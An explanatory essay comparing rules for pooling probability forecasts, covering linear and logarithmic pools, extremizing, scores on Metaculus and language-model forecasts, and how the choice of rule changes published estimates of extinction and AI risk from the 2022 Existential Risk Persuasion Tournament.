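Tammet and colleagues measured how much accuracy each rule loses when its assumptions fail. The table shows how far each rule's average logarithmic score falls below that of someone who knows the correct probability, in bits per question. "Multiplied odds" is the product of the forecasters' odds, which is right when their evidence is independent and the prior is 50%.

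| How the two forecasts arise | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applies, and nobody knows which | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A gambler who bets all her money at even odds, split between "yes" and "no" in proportion to a forecast, loses growth at the same rate. If the forecasters' evidence is independent, a gambler who used the linear pool would have about 54% as much money as one who used the correct rule after ten rounds, and 1/478 as much after a hundred.

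Counting the prior twice also lost 0.056 bits per question when the prior was 30%. When each forecaster had one private observation and one that both had seen, no single multiplier on the log-odds was exact, because the right adjustment depends on what the forecasters saw. Even the best multiplier lost 0.044 bits.

To measure the effect on decisions, Tammet and colleagues imagined a system that can send a possibly faulty answer for human review. Review costs a fraction c of the loss from releasing a fault, so it is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds c. With independent evidence and c at 50%, all three rules led to equally good decisions. At c = 20%, an averaging rule raised the avoidable expense by about 10%, from 0.165 to 0.182 of the possible loss per round.

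The linear and logarithmic pools differ little in the first row of the table because the simulated forecasts were mostly far from 0 and 1. For forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, the linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool gives 3%. If one of the two forecasters is right and nobody knows which, the logarithmic pool scores 0.48 bits worse than the linear pool on average, about 240 times the difference in the table.

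The choice of pool can also change whether a precaution seems worthwhile. Suppose the precaution costs 5% of the loss it would prevent. If the logarithmic pool gives 3% but the true probability is 25%, someone who skips the precaution because of the pool is worse off by an average of 20% of the possible loss. If the linear pool gives 25% but the true probability is 3%, someone who pays for the precaution because of the pool wastes an average of about 2%. Wrongly using the logarithmic pool is therefore the more expensive mistake for a precaution this cheap.

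Tammet and colleagues give results only for two forecasters and assume that the aggregator knows how the forecasts arose. They do not study how the aggregator could find this out.

### When extreme forecasters have seen more

Mennen's essay also prompted the simulation described earlier, in which forecasters see one evolving signal at different times and the logarithmic pool performs best. The signal's current value is always the best forecast of its later values, and neither the aggregator nor the forecaster herself knows when she saw it.

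In the simulation, the last expert to look at the signal knows everything the others knew and more, so the ideal rule would copy her forecast. The aggregator cannot identify her, but the logarithmic pool gives more influence to forecasts far from 50%, which tend to be the later ones. Its advantage over the linear pool was larger when the signal moved more. Extremizing would have been wrong because the experts' information overlapped as much as possible. Mennen at first objected that these experts were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after learning that they were calibrated.

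For a rare catastrophe, the same explanation can justify trusting a high outlier. If the signal starts at 1%, and nine experts read about 1% while a tenth reads 90%, the tenth may well have checked the signal after important news arrived. The correct probability could then be far above both the logarithmic pool of these ten forecasts (about 2.0%) and the linear pool (9.9%).

### Three cards

Ord's three-card example shows that no formula can be right in every case if it uses only the reported numbers. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to A, B and C. The highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards and privately write down the probability that C will win, and both write 50%. Anyone holding the king would have written 0, so C must have it and is certain to win.

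The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 50%. Even the rule for independent evidence, starting from C's one-in-three chance, gives only 67%. That rule fails because A's and B's cards are not independent once we know whether C has won. If C has lost, exactly one of them has the king. If A and B had both looked at A's card instead, they might again both write 50%, and 50% would then be correct.

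Someone who knows how the cards were dealt can work out the answer from the two numbers. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a case where this is impossible. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. Whatever she has seen, each agent gives a 50% probability that the delivery matches the order, although their combined information settles the answer.

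Chu and Shen tested language models on a longer version of this task, with several product specifications to compare. Combining the models' probabilities by the rule for independent evidence gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications themselves gave all 60.

Sometimes asking the experts one more question is enough. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025), experts estimate a quantity that is the sum of several independent signals, each zero on average. Each expert sees one private signal and one that everybody sees. No formula that uses only their estimates, and not how much information they share, can guarantee an improvement over guessing zero that lasts as the panel grows.

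Suppose two experts share a common signal of 2 and have private signals of 1 and −3, so that they estimate 3 and −1. If the aggregator asks the first expert to predict the second's estimate, she answers 2, which reveals the common signal. The aggregator can then subtract it from both estimates to recover the private signals, and add all three signals to get the correct total of 0. This works because the experts know how their information is structured, which members of a risk panel may not.

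### Hedgehogs and foxes

Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the logarithmic pool as a default, has a slogan that says to average probabilities when the forecasters are hedgehogs and take geometric means when they are foxes. A hedgehog here reasons from one set of assumptions without hedging, while a fox weighs several approaches and considers other people's arguments.

The first half of the slogan follows from the model of rival theories if the hedgehogs' theories exclude one another and one of them is right. The second half has less support, and Sevilla conceded that the argument for it was poor. Foxes who had weighed the same evidence correctly would agree, so any sensible rule would work. If they had separate evidence, the rule should multiply their odds. The logarithmic pool suits foxes who share most of their evidence and differ through random errors in judgement. It is plausible that foxes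 are like this, but being a fox doesn't require it.

### A guarantee that assumes nothing about the forecasters

Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the linear pool matches the Brier score and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic score, without assuming anything about where the forecasts come from. Under its matching score, each pool guarantees the largest improvement over copying the forecast of one forecaster picked at random, with probability proportional to her weight.

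Take forecasts of 10% and 50% with equal weights. The logarithmic scores below have their signs reversed, so lower is better in every row.

| Score and forecast | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, random forecaster | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Brier, linear pool (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic, random forecaster | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic, logarithmic pool (25%) | 1.39 | 0.29 |

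The linear pool gains 0.04 and the logarithmic pool about 0.11, whether or not the event happens. Under the Brier score, reporting 35% instead would gain about 0.11 if the event happened but less than 0.01 if it did not.

The proof uses the gap between the score a forecaster gets if the event happens and the score she gets if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, this gap is 1 − 2p, which is linear in her probability p. Under the logarithmic score, it is her log-odds. Averaging probabilities under the Brier score, or log-odds under the logarithmic score, therefore gives the pooled forecast a gap equal to the forecasters' average gap, so its advantage over their average score is the same on either outcome. A different forecast with an equal or larger guaranteed advantage would have to score at least as well as the pooled forecast on both outcomes. Someone who believed the pooled figure would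 then lose nothing by reporting the other one, which a proper scoring rule does not allow.

The guarantee covers only the smaller of the two gains, so it leaves out a large trade-off when the panel has a high outlier. When the example panel's tenth member says 90%, the logarithmic pool gains 0.23 in logarithmic score on either outcome. The linear pool gains 0.13 if there is no catastrophe and 1.82 if there is one. It therefore does better on average if the true probability is above about 5.7%, but the forecasters disagree about whether it is.

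A randomly chosen forecaster is also easy to beat when some forecasters are badly wrong. If one member gives the event a probability of exactly 0 and it happens, the randomly chosen forecaster's expected logarithmic score is minus infinity, so any forecast above 0 beats it.

### Which model fits a dogmatist?

A dogmatist who reasons from a single theory most resembles the hedgehog in the model of rival theories. Her forecast probably doesn't reflect evidence that only she holds. To move from a 1% prior to 90%, she would need evidence about 900 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and she could usually show evidence that strong to her colleagues.

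If this model is right, the aggregator needs to judge the chance that the dogmatist is right and the others are wrong. The table shows the chance that each pooling rule implies. This is the value that would produce the rule's result for all ten members, assuming that the rule's result for the nine ordinary members is correct if the dogmatist is wrong.

| Rule | Tenth member says 90% | Tenth member says one in a million |
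|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10% | 10% |
| Winsorized mean | 1.5% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2% | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.2% | 61% |
| Median | 0.6% | 0 |

The linear pool gives the outlier a one-in-ten chance of being right whether she dismisses the danger or expects it. The logarithmic pool treats her as more likely right than wrong when she dismisses it, and as almost certainly wrong when she expects it. An aggregator might have grounds for this unequal treatment, for example if low forecasts on similar questions had usually come from better-informed people. Without such grounds, it is hard to defend under this model. The linear pool's one in ten is not neutral either, since a theory does not become more likely to be right because one of ten panelists holds it.

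The model of rival theories may not apply to AI risk, because it requires one of the theories to be right and they could all be wrong. The theories may also overlap. A forecaster at 90% and another at 5% may agree about most of the mechanism and differ on one step. Many forecasters have read the same public arguments, which rules out simply multiplying their odds, but some may know things from their own work that others don't. There is no agreed base rate from which to measure anyone's evidence, and no series of past outcomes to show whether extreme forecasters are usually informed or mistaken. The staff can learn some of this by asking members which evidence they rely on, who else has seen it, and what they would forecast if their main theory were false.

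## Which rules have scored best, and do the scores carry over to rare catastrophes?

An aggregator who cannot tell which model fits her panel can apply several rules to old forecasts with known outcomes and check which rule would have scored best. On public forecasting questions, the logarithmic pool has usually beaten the linear pool by a small margin. In recent tests with language models, the linear pool has scored as well or better.

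### Geopolitical forecasts

Jaime Sevilla's original case for the logarithmic pool rested mainly on one data set. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled the forecasts of more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their rule averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor above 1. It had the best Brier score of the rules they compared. The plain logarithmic pool did worse than some of the more complex rules, but it beat the linear pool and the median.

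A forecast of one in a million could hardly have appeared in data of this kind. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes a related collection of 166 questions from 2011 to 2013, in which experts gave probabilities to two decimal places, so someone who put an event at 0.3% had to enter either 0 or 1%. Analysts clip such zeros before pooling. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) changes forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999, citing work by Satopää's group for the reason. Under that convention, a forecast of one in a billion entered as 0 counts as 0.1%.

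In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the linear and logarithmic pools performed about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the choice of pool makes little difference. When Sevilla simulated panels of ten whose forecasts ran from 10% to 90%, the two pools typically differed by less than three percentage points.

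### Metaculus

In 2021 an analyst writing as Simon M ran a larger comparison on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events. It covered 847 resolved yes/no questions, with a median of about 78 forecasters per question. The logarithmic scores here and below have their signs reversed, so lower is better.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Logarithmic score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic score, recent forecasts weighted more |
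|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The logarithmic pool scored best and the linear pool worst in every column, but the gaps are small. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool scored the same as a forecaster who always assigned a probability of 66.4% to the outcome that occurred. For the linear pool, the equivalent probability was 64.5%.

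Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the pooling rule. It improved the linear pool's logarithmic score by 0.046, while switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool improved the score by 0.029. A linear pool with these weights beat a logarithmic pool without them. Metaculus's own combined forecast, which also took account of each forecaster's past accuracy, scored 0.359 on the 722 questions where it was available, although Simon M noted that it had since done less well.

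Some of the differences shrank as the site's forecasters improved. On the latest 330 questions, with recent forecasts weighted more, the logarithmic pool's lead over the median fell from 0.010 to 0.004 in logarithmic score. Its lead over the linear pool fell from 0.006 to 0.004 in Brier score, but only from 0.021 to 0.020 in logarithmic score.

The results show how much such rankings depend on the habits of a particular crowd. Simon M also tried the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without adjusting "yes" and "no" to add up to 100%. This formula never gives a higher probability than the logarithmic pool, and it scored slightly better because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". When Sevilla swapped "yes" and "no" in every question, the formula did much worse. In a later test without the swap, it no longer beat the logarithmic pool.

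### Does the logarithmic pool win only because it is more extreme?

Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which can change the estimate substantially. A factor of 2 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, raising the probability from 75% to 90%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average of probabilities tends to need to be made more extreme. Random error pulls the average towards 50%, though it doesn't do this to the median or, arguably, to the mean of the log-odds. Forecasters also hold separate evidence, which can justify more confidence when combined.

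If random error is the main problem, extremizing could give the linear pool much of the advantage that the logarithmic pool already has. For example, forecasts of 80% and 98% combine to 89% in a linear pool and 93.3% in a logarithmic pool. Extremizing the 89% by a factor of 1.26 also gives 93.3%.

Sevilla later scored both pools on 899 Metaculus questions, with and without extremizing. The factors were between 1.5 and 1.6.

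| Rule | Logarithmic score, equal weights | Logarithmic score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremized | 0.399 | 0.355 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized | 0.391 | 0.350 |

The extremized linear pool beat the plain logarithmic pool. Extremizing both pools cut the logarithmic pool's lead over the linear pool from 0.029 to 0.008 with equal weights, and from 0.022 to 0.005 with the other weights. About three-quarters of its advantage on Metaculus therefore came from producing more extreme forecasts. The remaining lead is too small to be strong evidence that the logarithmic pool is better, especially as Sevilla chose its extremizing factors to suit the questions he was scoring.

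An analyst who extremizes is betting that the crowd is underconfident. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 90% and she extremizes it by a factor of 2.5, to 99.6%. If the event happens, her logarithmic score improves by 0.10. If it doesn't, her score worsens by 3.2. If 90% was the correct probability, her score worsens by 0.23 on average, even though it improves nine times out of ten. When Simon M applied a factor of 2.5 on Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more, the logarithmic pool's Brier score improved from 0.116 to 0.115, but its logarithmic score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386.

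The right extremizing factor is also uncertain. Satopää and colleagues' data put it between 1.16 and 3.92, which would turn a pooled 90% into anything from 93% to 99.98%. Simon M argued that extremizing had worked on Metaculus because the site's forecasters were underconfident before about 2020, and that they had since improved. In a separate paper, Satopää et al. (2014) treat extremizing as an ad hoc repair. They argue that if it helps, forecasters probably differ because they interpret different information, in which case averaging is the wrong starting point.

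The best score in Sevilla's test, 0.340, came from a rule that extremizes away from a base rate. Neyman and Roughgarden had derived a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters, n:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, for a large crowd. It gives the best guarantee against the least favourable arrangement of the forecasters' information, provided that each additional forecaster adds less than the one before. Sevilla combined it with the 36% of Metaculus questions that had resolved "yes". He knew that figure only in hindsight, although it had been fairly stable. Neyman cautioned that the theorem concerns estimates of quantities rather than log-odds, and that the factor should ultimately come from data.

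For a rare catastrophe, the base rate matters far more than the extremizing factor. The nine ordinary members of the example panel have a logarithmic pool of 1.20%. Extremizing it away from 50% by a factor of 1.55, which worked well on Metaculus, lowers it to 0.11%. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor with the Metaculus base rate of 36% lowers it to 0.12%. The same factor with a base rate of 1% raises it slightly, to 1.3%. The first two adjustments cut the estimate about tenfold only because ordinary forecasting questions resolve "yes" fairly often.

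### Pools of language models

Forecasts by language models now provide much larger tests. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* uses ForecastBench, a growing collection of forecasting questions, to test whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. It covers 70 models and 1,121 pairs in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. The table shows how often a pair did at least as well as the best single model in its group, and how often it came within 5% of that model's Brier score.

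| Rule | Matched or beat the best model | Within 5% of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 65.1% |
| Logarithmic pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 41.7% |

With equal weights, neither pool has a clear advantage. Learning the weights from past questions helped the linear pool much more than the logarithmic pool, partly because of the study's design. The study chose the weights to minimise the Brier score, which the linear pool matches. It also didn't require the weights to add up to 1. Weights with a low total reduce every forecast in a linear pool but pull every forecast towards 50% in a logarithmic pool, so the two rules could correct different kinds of bias.

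The study cannot show how the pooling rules handle a dogmatic model that assigns probability 0, because it applies the same convention to every rule. If any model assigns 0 and none assigns 1, the combined forecast is 0. A zero therefore overrides the other forecasts even in the linear pool, whereas it would normally do so in the logarithmic pool but not the linear one.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 language models on questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. A model's training data may include the outcomes of old questions, so the main test used 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The linear pool did best of the three rules, with a Brier score of 0.313, followed by the median at 0.343 and then the logarithmic pool. For the ten models that ran on their developers' servers, the scores were 0.312 for the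 linear pool, 0.343 for the median and 0.360 for the logarithmic pool.

This order is the reverse of the one on Metaculus, where forecasters were underconfident and the more extreme rule scored better. Forecasters' over- or underconfidence probably explains both results. Here, all three pools did worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, and the linear pool was on the right side of 50% for only 51% of the questions. When forecasters are confident but have almost no information, a rule scores better the closer it stays to 50%.

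Douven also trained two rules on 160 earlier questions. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. The regression gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight depended more on how much its errors differed from the other models' errors than on its accuracy.

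### Extreme financial losses

Forecasts of financial losses come closer to tail risk. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, the 2025 study of 90 forecasting methods, covers six national stock indices. Each method forecasts the loss that the index should exceed on only 2.5% of days, and the average loss on those days. The scores below are percentage improvements over a simple benchmark based on the previous 250 days, averaged over the six indices and five scoring rules. The columns differ in how many days of past data the methods could use.

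| Way of combining the 90 methods | 1,800 days of data | 900 days of data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the loss figures | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Median | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Trimmed equally at both ends | 14.0 | 15.1 |
| Most pessimistic forecasts dropped | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Mildest forecasts dropped | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Probabilities averaged | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 14.4 | 15.7 |

With 1,800 days of data, ordinary trimming did no better than the simple average, and with 900 days it did only slightly better. Dropping the most pessimistic forecasts made the scores worse in both cases. Dropping the mildest forecasts helped with 1,800 days, as it had on the FTSE 100, but with 900 days it did no better than ordinary trimming. A more flexible version could trim either end, by different amounts for each of the two loss measures. In principle it can reproduce any of the other rules,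 but it scored only 13.8 and 14.6 because it had more settings to estimate from the same data.

Averaging probabilities applies the linear pool to whole distributions of losses, so a few pessimistic methods fatten the tail of the combined forecast, much as a high outlier raises the linear pool on a risk panel. The fatter tail was an advantage here, but the advantage shrank when the study combined a small, varied selection of methods instead of all 90. With six methods and 900 days of data, averaging probabilities scored 15.4 and the simple average scored 15.2, while weighting by past accuracy scored 17.4.

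These results favour keeping pessimistic forecasts, at least where forecasters tend to understate losses. However, they concern losses that happen often enough to test the forecasts. A loss with a 2.5% chance each day should occur about 45 times in the 1,800 days that the study scored, on each of six indices, so the analysts could learn that the forecasts were too mild. The trimmed pools of economists' inflation forecasts, discussed earlier, could also be checked often because inflation figures appear regularly.

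### What a 1% limit conceals

The Metaculus comparison is the main evidence for the logarithmic pool on public questions, but it included no dogmatists with forecasts near zero. Simon M's script read the forecasts on a grid from 1% to 99%, in steps of one percentage point, so a member who gave an event a one-in-a-million chance would count as giving it at least 1%.

The crowds were also large enough that no single member could decide the result under either rule. On a question with 78 forecasters, one person moving from 50% to the 1% limit lowers a logarithmic pool from 50% to 48.5% and a linear pool from 50% to 49.4%.

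With a smaller panel and no 1% limit, a different rule could have won. Suppose nine members of a panel of ten say 50%, the correct probability, and the tenth knows nothing and says one in a million. The linear pool is 45% and the logarithmic pool is 20%. The logarithmic pool scores 0.81 worse than the linear pool if the event happens and 0.37 better if it doesn't, an average loss of 0.22. If one question in eight had such a member, these losses would cancel its lead of 0.029 on each of the other seven. With the 1% limit, the average loss is only 0.02, so the limit keeps about nine-tenths of the loss out of the scores.

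A near-zero forecaster who usually had good information would increase the logarithmic pool's lead instead. We can't tell from the Metaculus scores which kind is more common, because the grid recorded both kinds' forecasts as 1%.

### How many questions would it take?

One could try to repeat the comparison with forecasts of rare events. Suppose that, for a long series of independent events, one forecaster gives each event a probability of 0.1%, another gives each 1%, and one of them is right.

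Whenever an event fails to happen, the 0.1% forecaster has the better logarithmic score, by ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905. Whenever one happens, she has the worse score, by ln 10, or 2.303. If 0.1% is the true probability, her average lead per question is

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 = 0.0067

The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is 0.073, about eleven times as large as the lead. Averaging over N questions divides the standard deviation by √N. The lead therefore reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

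N = (2 × 0.073 / 0.0067)²

which is about 470. The same calculation with a true probability of 1% gives the following.

| True probability | Average lead of the correct forecaster | Standard deviation per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0067 | 0.073 | about 470 |
| 1% | 0.0141 | 0.230 | about 1,070 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. If 0.1% is right, 470 questions will contain less than half an event on average, and there is a 62% chance of none. The correct forecaster will score worse if two or more events occur, which has about an 8% chance. Dividing both forecasts by ten multiplies the number of questions by about ten, to 4,700 and 10,800. Real catastrophes are also not independent. One war could cause a famine, an epidemic and a financial collapse, which would settle many questions at once.

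Under the Brier score, it takes about 200 questions to reach the threshold if 0.1% is right and 1,960 if 1% is right. Reaching the threshold can mean little in a tail. If 0.1% is right, most series of 200 questions would contain no event, and the forecaster with the lower number wins every series without an event, whichever forecast is correct.

Comparing pooling rules can take even more data than comparing forecasters. For the nine ordinary members of the example panel, the logarithmic pool is 1.20% and the linear pool is 2.54%. Separating the two at two standard errors would take about 1,360 questions with forecasts like these if the logarithmic pool is right, and about 1,740 if the linear pool is right. Adding a dogmatist at 90% widens the gap, with pools of 2.3% and 11.3%, so the number of questions needed falls to about 77 and 129, respectively. But each of those questions must have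 a panel with the same sort of outlier, and the risk must be as high as 2.3% or 11.3%.

### Why ordinary questions drown out the tail

Adding rare events to a set of ordinary questions does not solve the problem, because errors on the rare events barely change the average score. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong forecast is the square of its distance from the true probability. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but her expected penalty is only 0.009², or 0.000081, the same as for saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%.

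A pooling rule that estimates a 0.1% risk as 1% adds only 0.000081 to its expected Brier score on that question. The gap between the linear and logarithmic pools on Metaculus was 0.008, about a hundred times larger. Making the same tenfold error on a hundred tail questions would add 0.0081 in total, as much as being nine percentage points off on a single question about an even chance. A rule could therefore rank first by being slightly better on elections and sports, and still be useless for estimating catastrophic risks.

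The logarithmic score is more sensitive. Under it, saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected score as much as saying 56% when the true probability is 50%, and saying 0.1% when it is 1% worsens it as much as saying 58% when it is 50%. Such errors would show up in a large enough set of questions, but the penalties are modest compared with the average score of about 0.4 on Metaculus and easy to miss among ordinary mistakes.

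### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best direct test so far comes from the tournament in which superforecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity without changing one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the tournament's short-range questions. It reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and that 38 questions on biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and progress in AI had resolved by mid-2025.

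The median forecast was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by about one standard deviation. That is good evidence for pooling, but the institute compared the median with individual forecasts, so the result does not show whether the linear or logarithmic pool would have done better still. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, whereas a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

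Two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. The median was probably a little better than the no-change formula but did not beat the trend formula. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

A no-change formula gives much the same forecasts as a dogmatist who always dismisses the danger. If all 38 questions had concerned independent events, each with a true probability of 1%, there would have been a 68% chance that none of them happened. In that case, anyone who had answered 0 every time would have had a perfect score. Over a short period without a catastrophe, the low outlier and the pooling rule that follows her forecast therefore tend to score well, whether or not she knows anything about the risk.

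The low forecasts on AI did badly. Participants had forecast how well AI systems would do on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when one would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on these four measures an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

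No pooling rule would have produced a good Olympiad forecast. With equal weight on the two groups' figures, the linear pool is 5.5% and the logarithmic pool is 4.5%. Both groups' figures were too low, so averaging could not cancel their errors. Participants did not underestimate change in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. A rule that leans towards forecasts of little change would therefore have improved the carbon capture forecast but worsened the Olympiad forecast.

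The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, but with only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. Tournament organisers had expected such difficulties. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that the field suffers from "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

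On Metaculus, among language models and in the financial study, better weights improved pooled forecasts more than a better formula did. In the tournament, however, weighting participants by short-run accuracy would give roughly the same pooled estimate of a long-run risk as weighting them equally, because accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar answers. The next group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030.

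## How much does the rule change published estimates of extinction and AI risk?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the linear pool of participants' forecasts of extinction from AI, expressed as an annual risk, is 22 times the logarithmic pool. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez collected four estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war. Their linear pool is about 1.1% and their logarithmic pool about 0.84%, a difference that would change few decisions.

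### The tournament and its medians

Over four stages, the tournament's 169 participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons, and competed for prizes for the quality of those reasons. Because nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. They scored better the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

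Respondents to the question on AI extinction estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people. The institute reports each group's median estimate.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Using the median limits the effect of a few very high forecasts. One superforecaster's first answer for 2030 was 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone would put the linear pool at at least about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the group's median of one in a million.

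But medians also leave out most of the disagreement among individual forecasters. Among the 156 participants who gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability above zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%. Pooling only the two groups' medians for 2100, with equal weights, makes the choice of rule look unimportant, because the linear pool is 1.7% and the logarithmic pool is 1.1%.

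### The same forecasts under three rules

The table pools the forecasts of all participants who answered each question, both superforecasters and specialists. It leaves out forecasts of exactly 0 and converts each of the others into a constant annual risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Linear pool | Median | Logarithmic pool | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
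| Any cause | 0.165% | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 12 |
| AI | 0.120% | 0.0129% | 0.00548% | 22 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0208% | 0.00128% | 0.00094% | 22 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.0084% | 0.000064% | 0.000047% | 179 |

Over the whole period, the three annual figures for AI amount to about 8.9%, 1.0% and 0.43%. Pooling the forecasts for the whole period directly would bring the first and last somewhat closer together. The gap between the rules is larger than that between the two groups, since the AI experts' median for 2100 is only eight times the superforecasters'.

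The linear pool depends heavily on a few people. The highest AI forecast, about 92% by 2100, contributes 17% of the pooled annual figure, while the less worried half of the participants together contribute at most 5%.

One forecaster matters far more on natural extinction. This person gave a 50% chance that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes would end humanity by 2100, which accounts for 70% of the linear pool. Removing that answer lowers the pool from 0.0084% to 0.0025% a year. Humanity's long survival is evidence against the 50% answer, since we would probably not have lasted this long if natural hazards were that dangerous. There is no comparable record for judging the forecaster who gave AI 92%.

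The rule also changes how much of the total extinction risk the listed causes account for. The linear pools for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to 90% of the linear pool for extinction from any cause, which leaves a plausible remainder for engineered pathogens and other omitted causes. The medians for the same causes add up to only 50% of the median for any cause, and the logarithmic pools to 48%. Part of that shortfall could be real risk from other causes, but because the linear pools leave only 10% unexplained, most of it probably arises because medians and logarithmic pools are not additive.

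### Seven forecasts of zero

Of the 163 participants who answered the question on AI extinction, seven gave exactly 0, and six of those were superforecasters. Ten participants gave 0 for nuclear extinction, and five gave 0 for extinction from any cause. If the zeros are kept, the zero veto makes the logarithmic pool 0 for all three questions.

Analysts usually remove the zeros, but they could also replace them with a small number. The table gives the resulting risk of extinction from AI by 2100, calculated by pooling annual risks and converting the result back.

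| Treatment of the seven zeros | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 8.9% | 0.43% |
| Replaced by one in a thousand | 8.6% | 0.40% |
| Replaced by one in a million | 8.6% | 0.30% |
| Replaced by one in 100 billion, the lowest other forecast | 8.6% | 0.18% |
| Kept | 8.6% | 0 |

Removing a forecast from a pool has the same effect as replacing it with the pooled result of the others. Removing the seven zeros therefore treats those forecasters as if they had said 0.43% under the logarithmic pool, or 8.9% under the linear pool. Both figures are far above what they are likely to have meant.

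A literal 0 seems unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, which is the argument for removing such answers. But the people who wrote 0 probably meant that the risk was extremely small. If so, replacing the 0 with a very small number represents their view better than removing it, and the logarithmic pool should fall by up to a factor of about two. Removal would be right only for someone who misread the question or did not take it seriously.

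### Weights, wording and membership

Giving more weight to participants with good reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, would lower the estimates. The median forecast of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though only five experts were in that group. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which would have lowered their scores.

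These scores probably don't measure knowledge of the danger. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Short-run accuracy is no substitute, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that it did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

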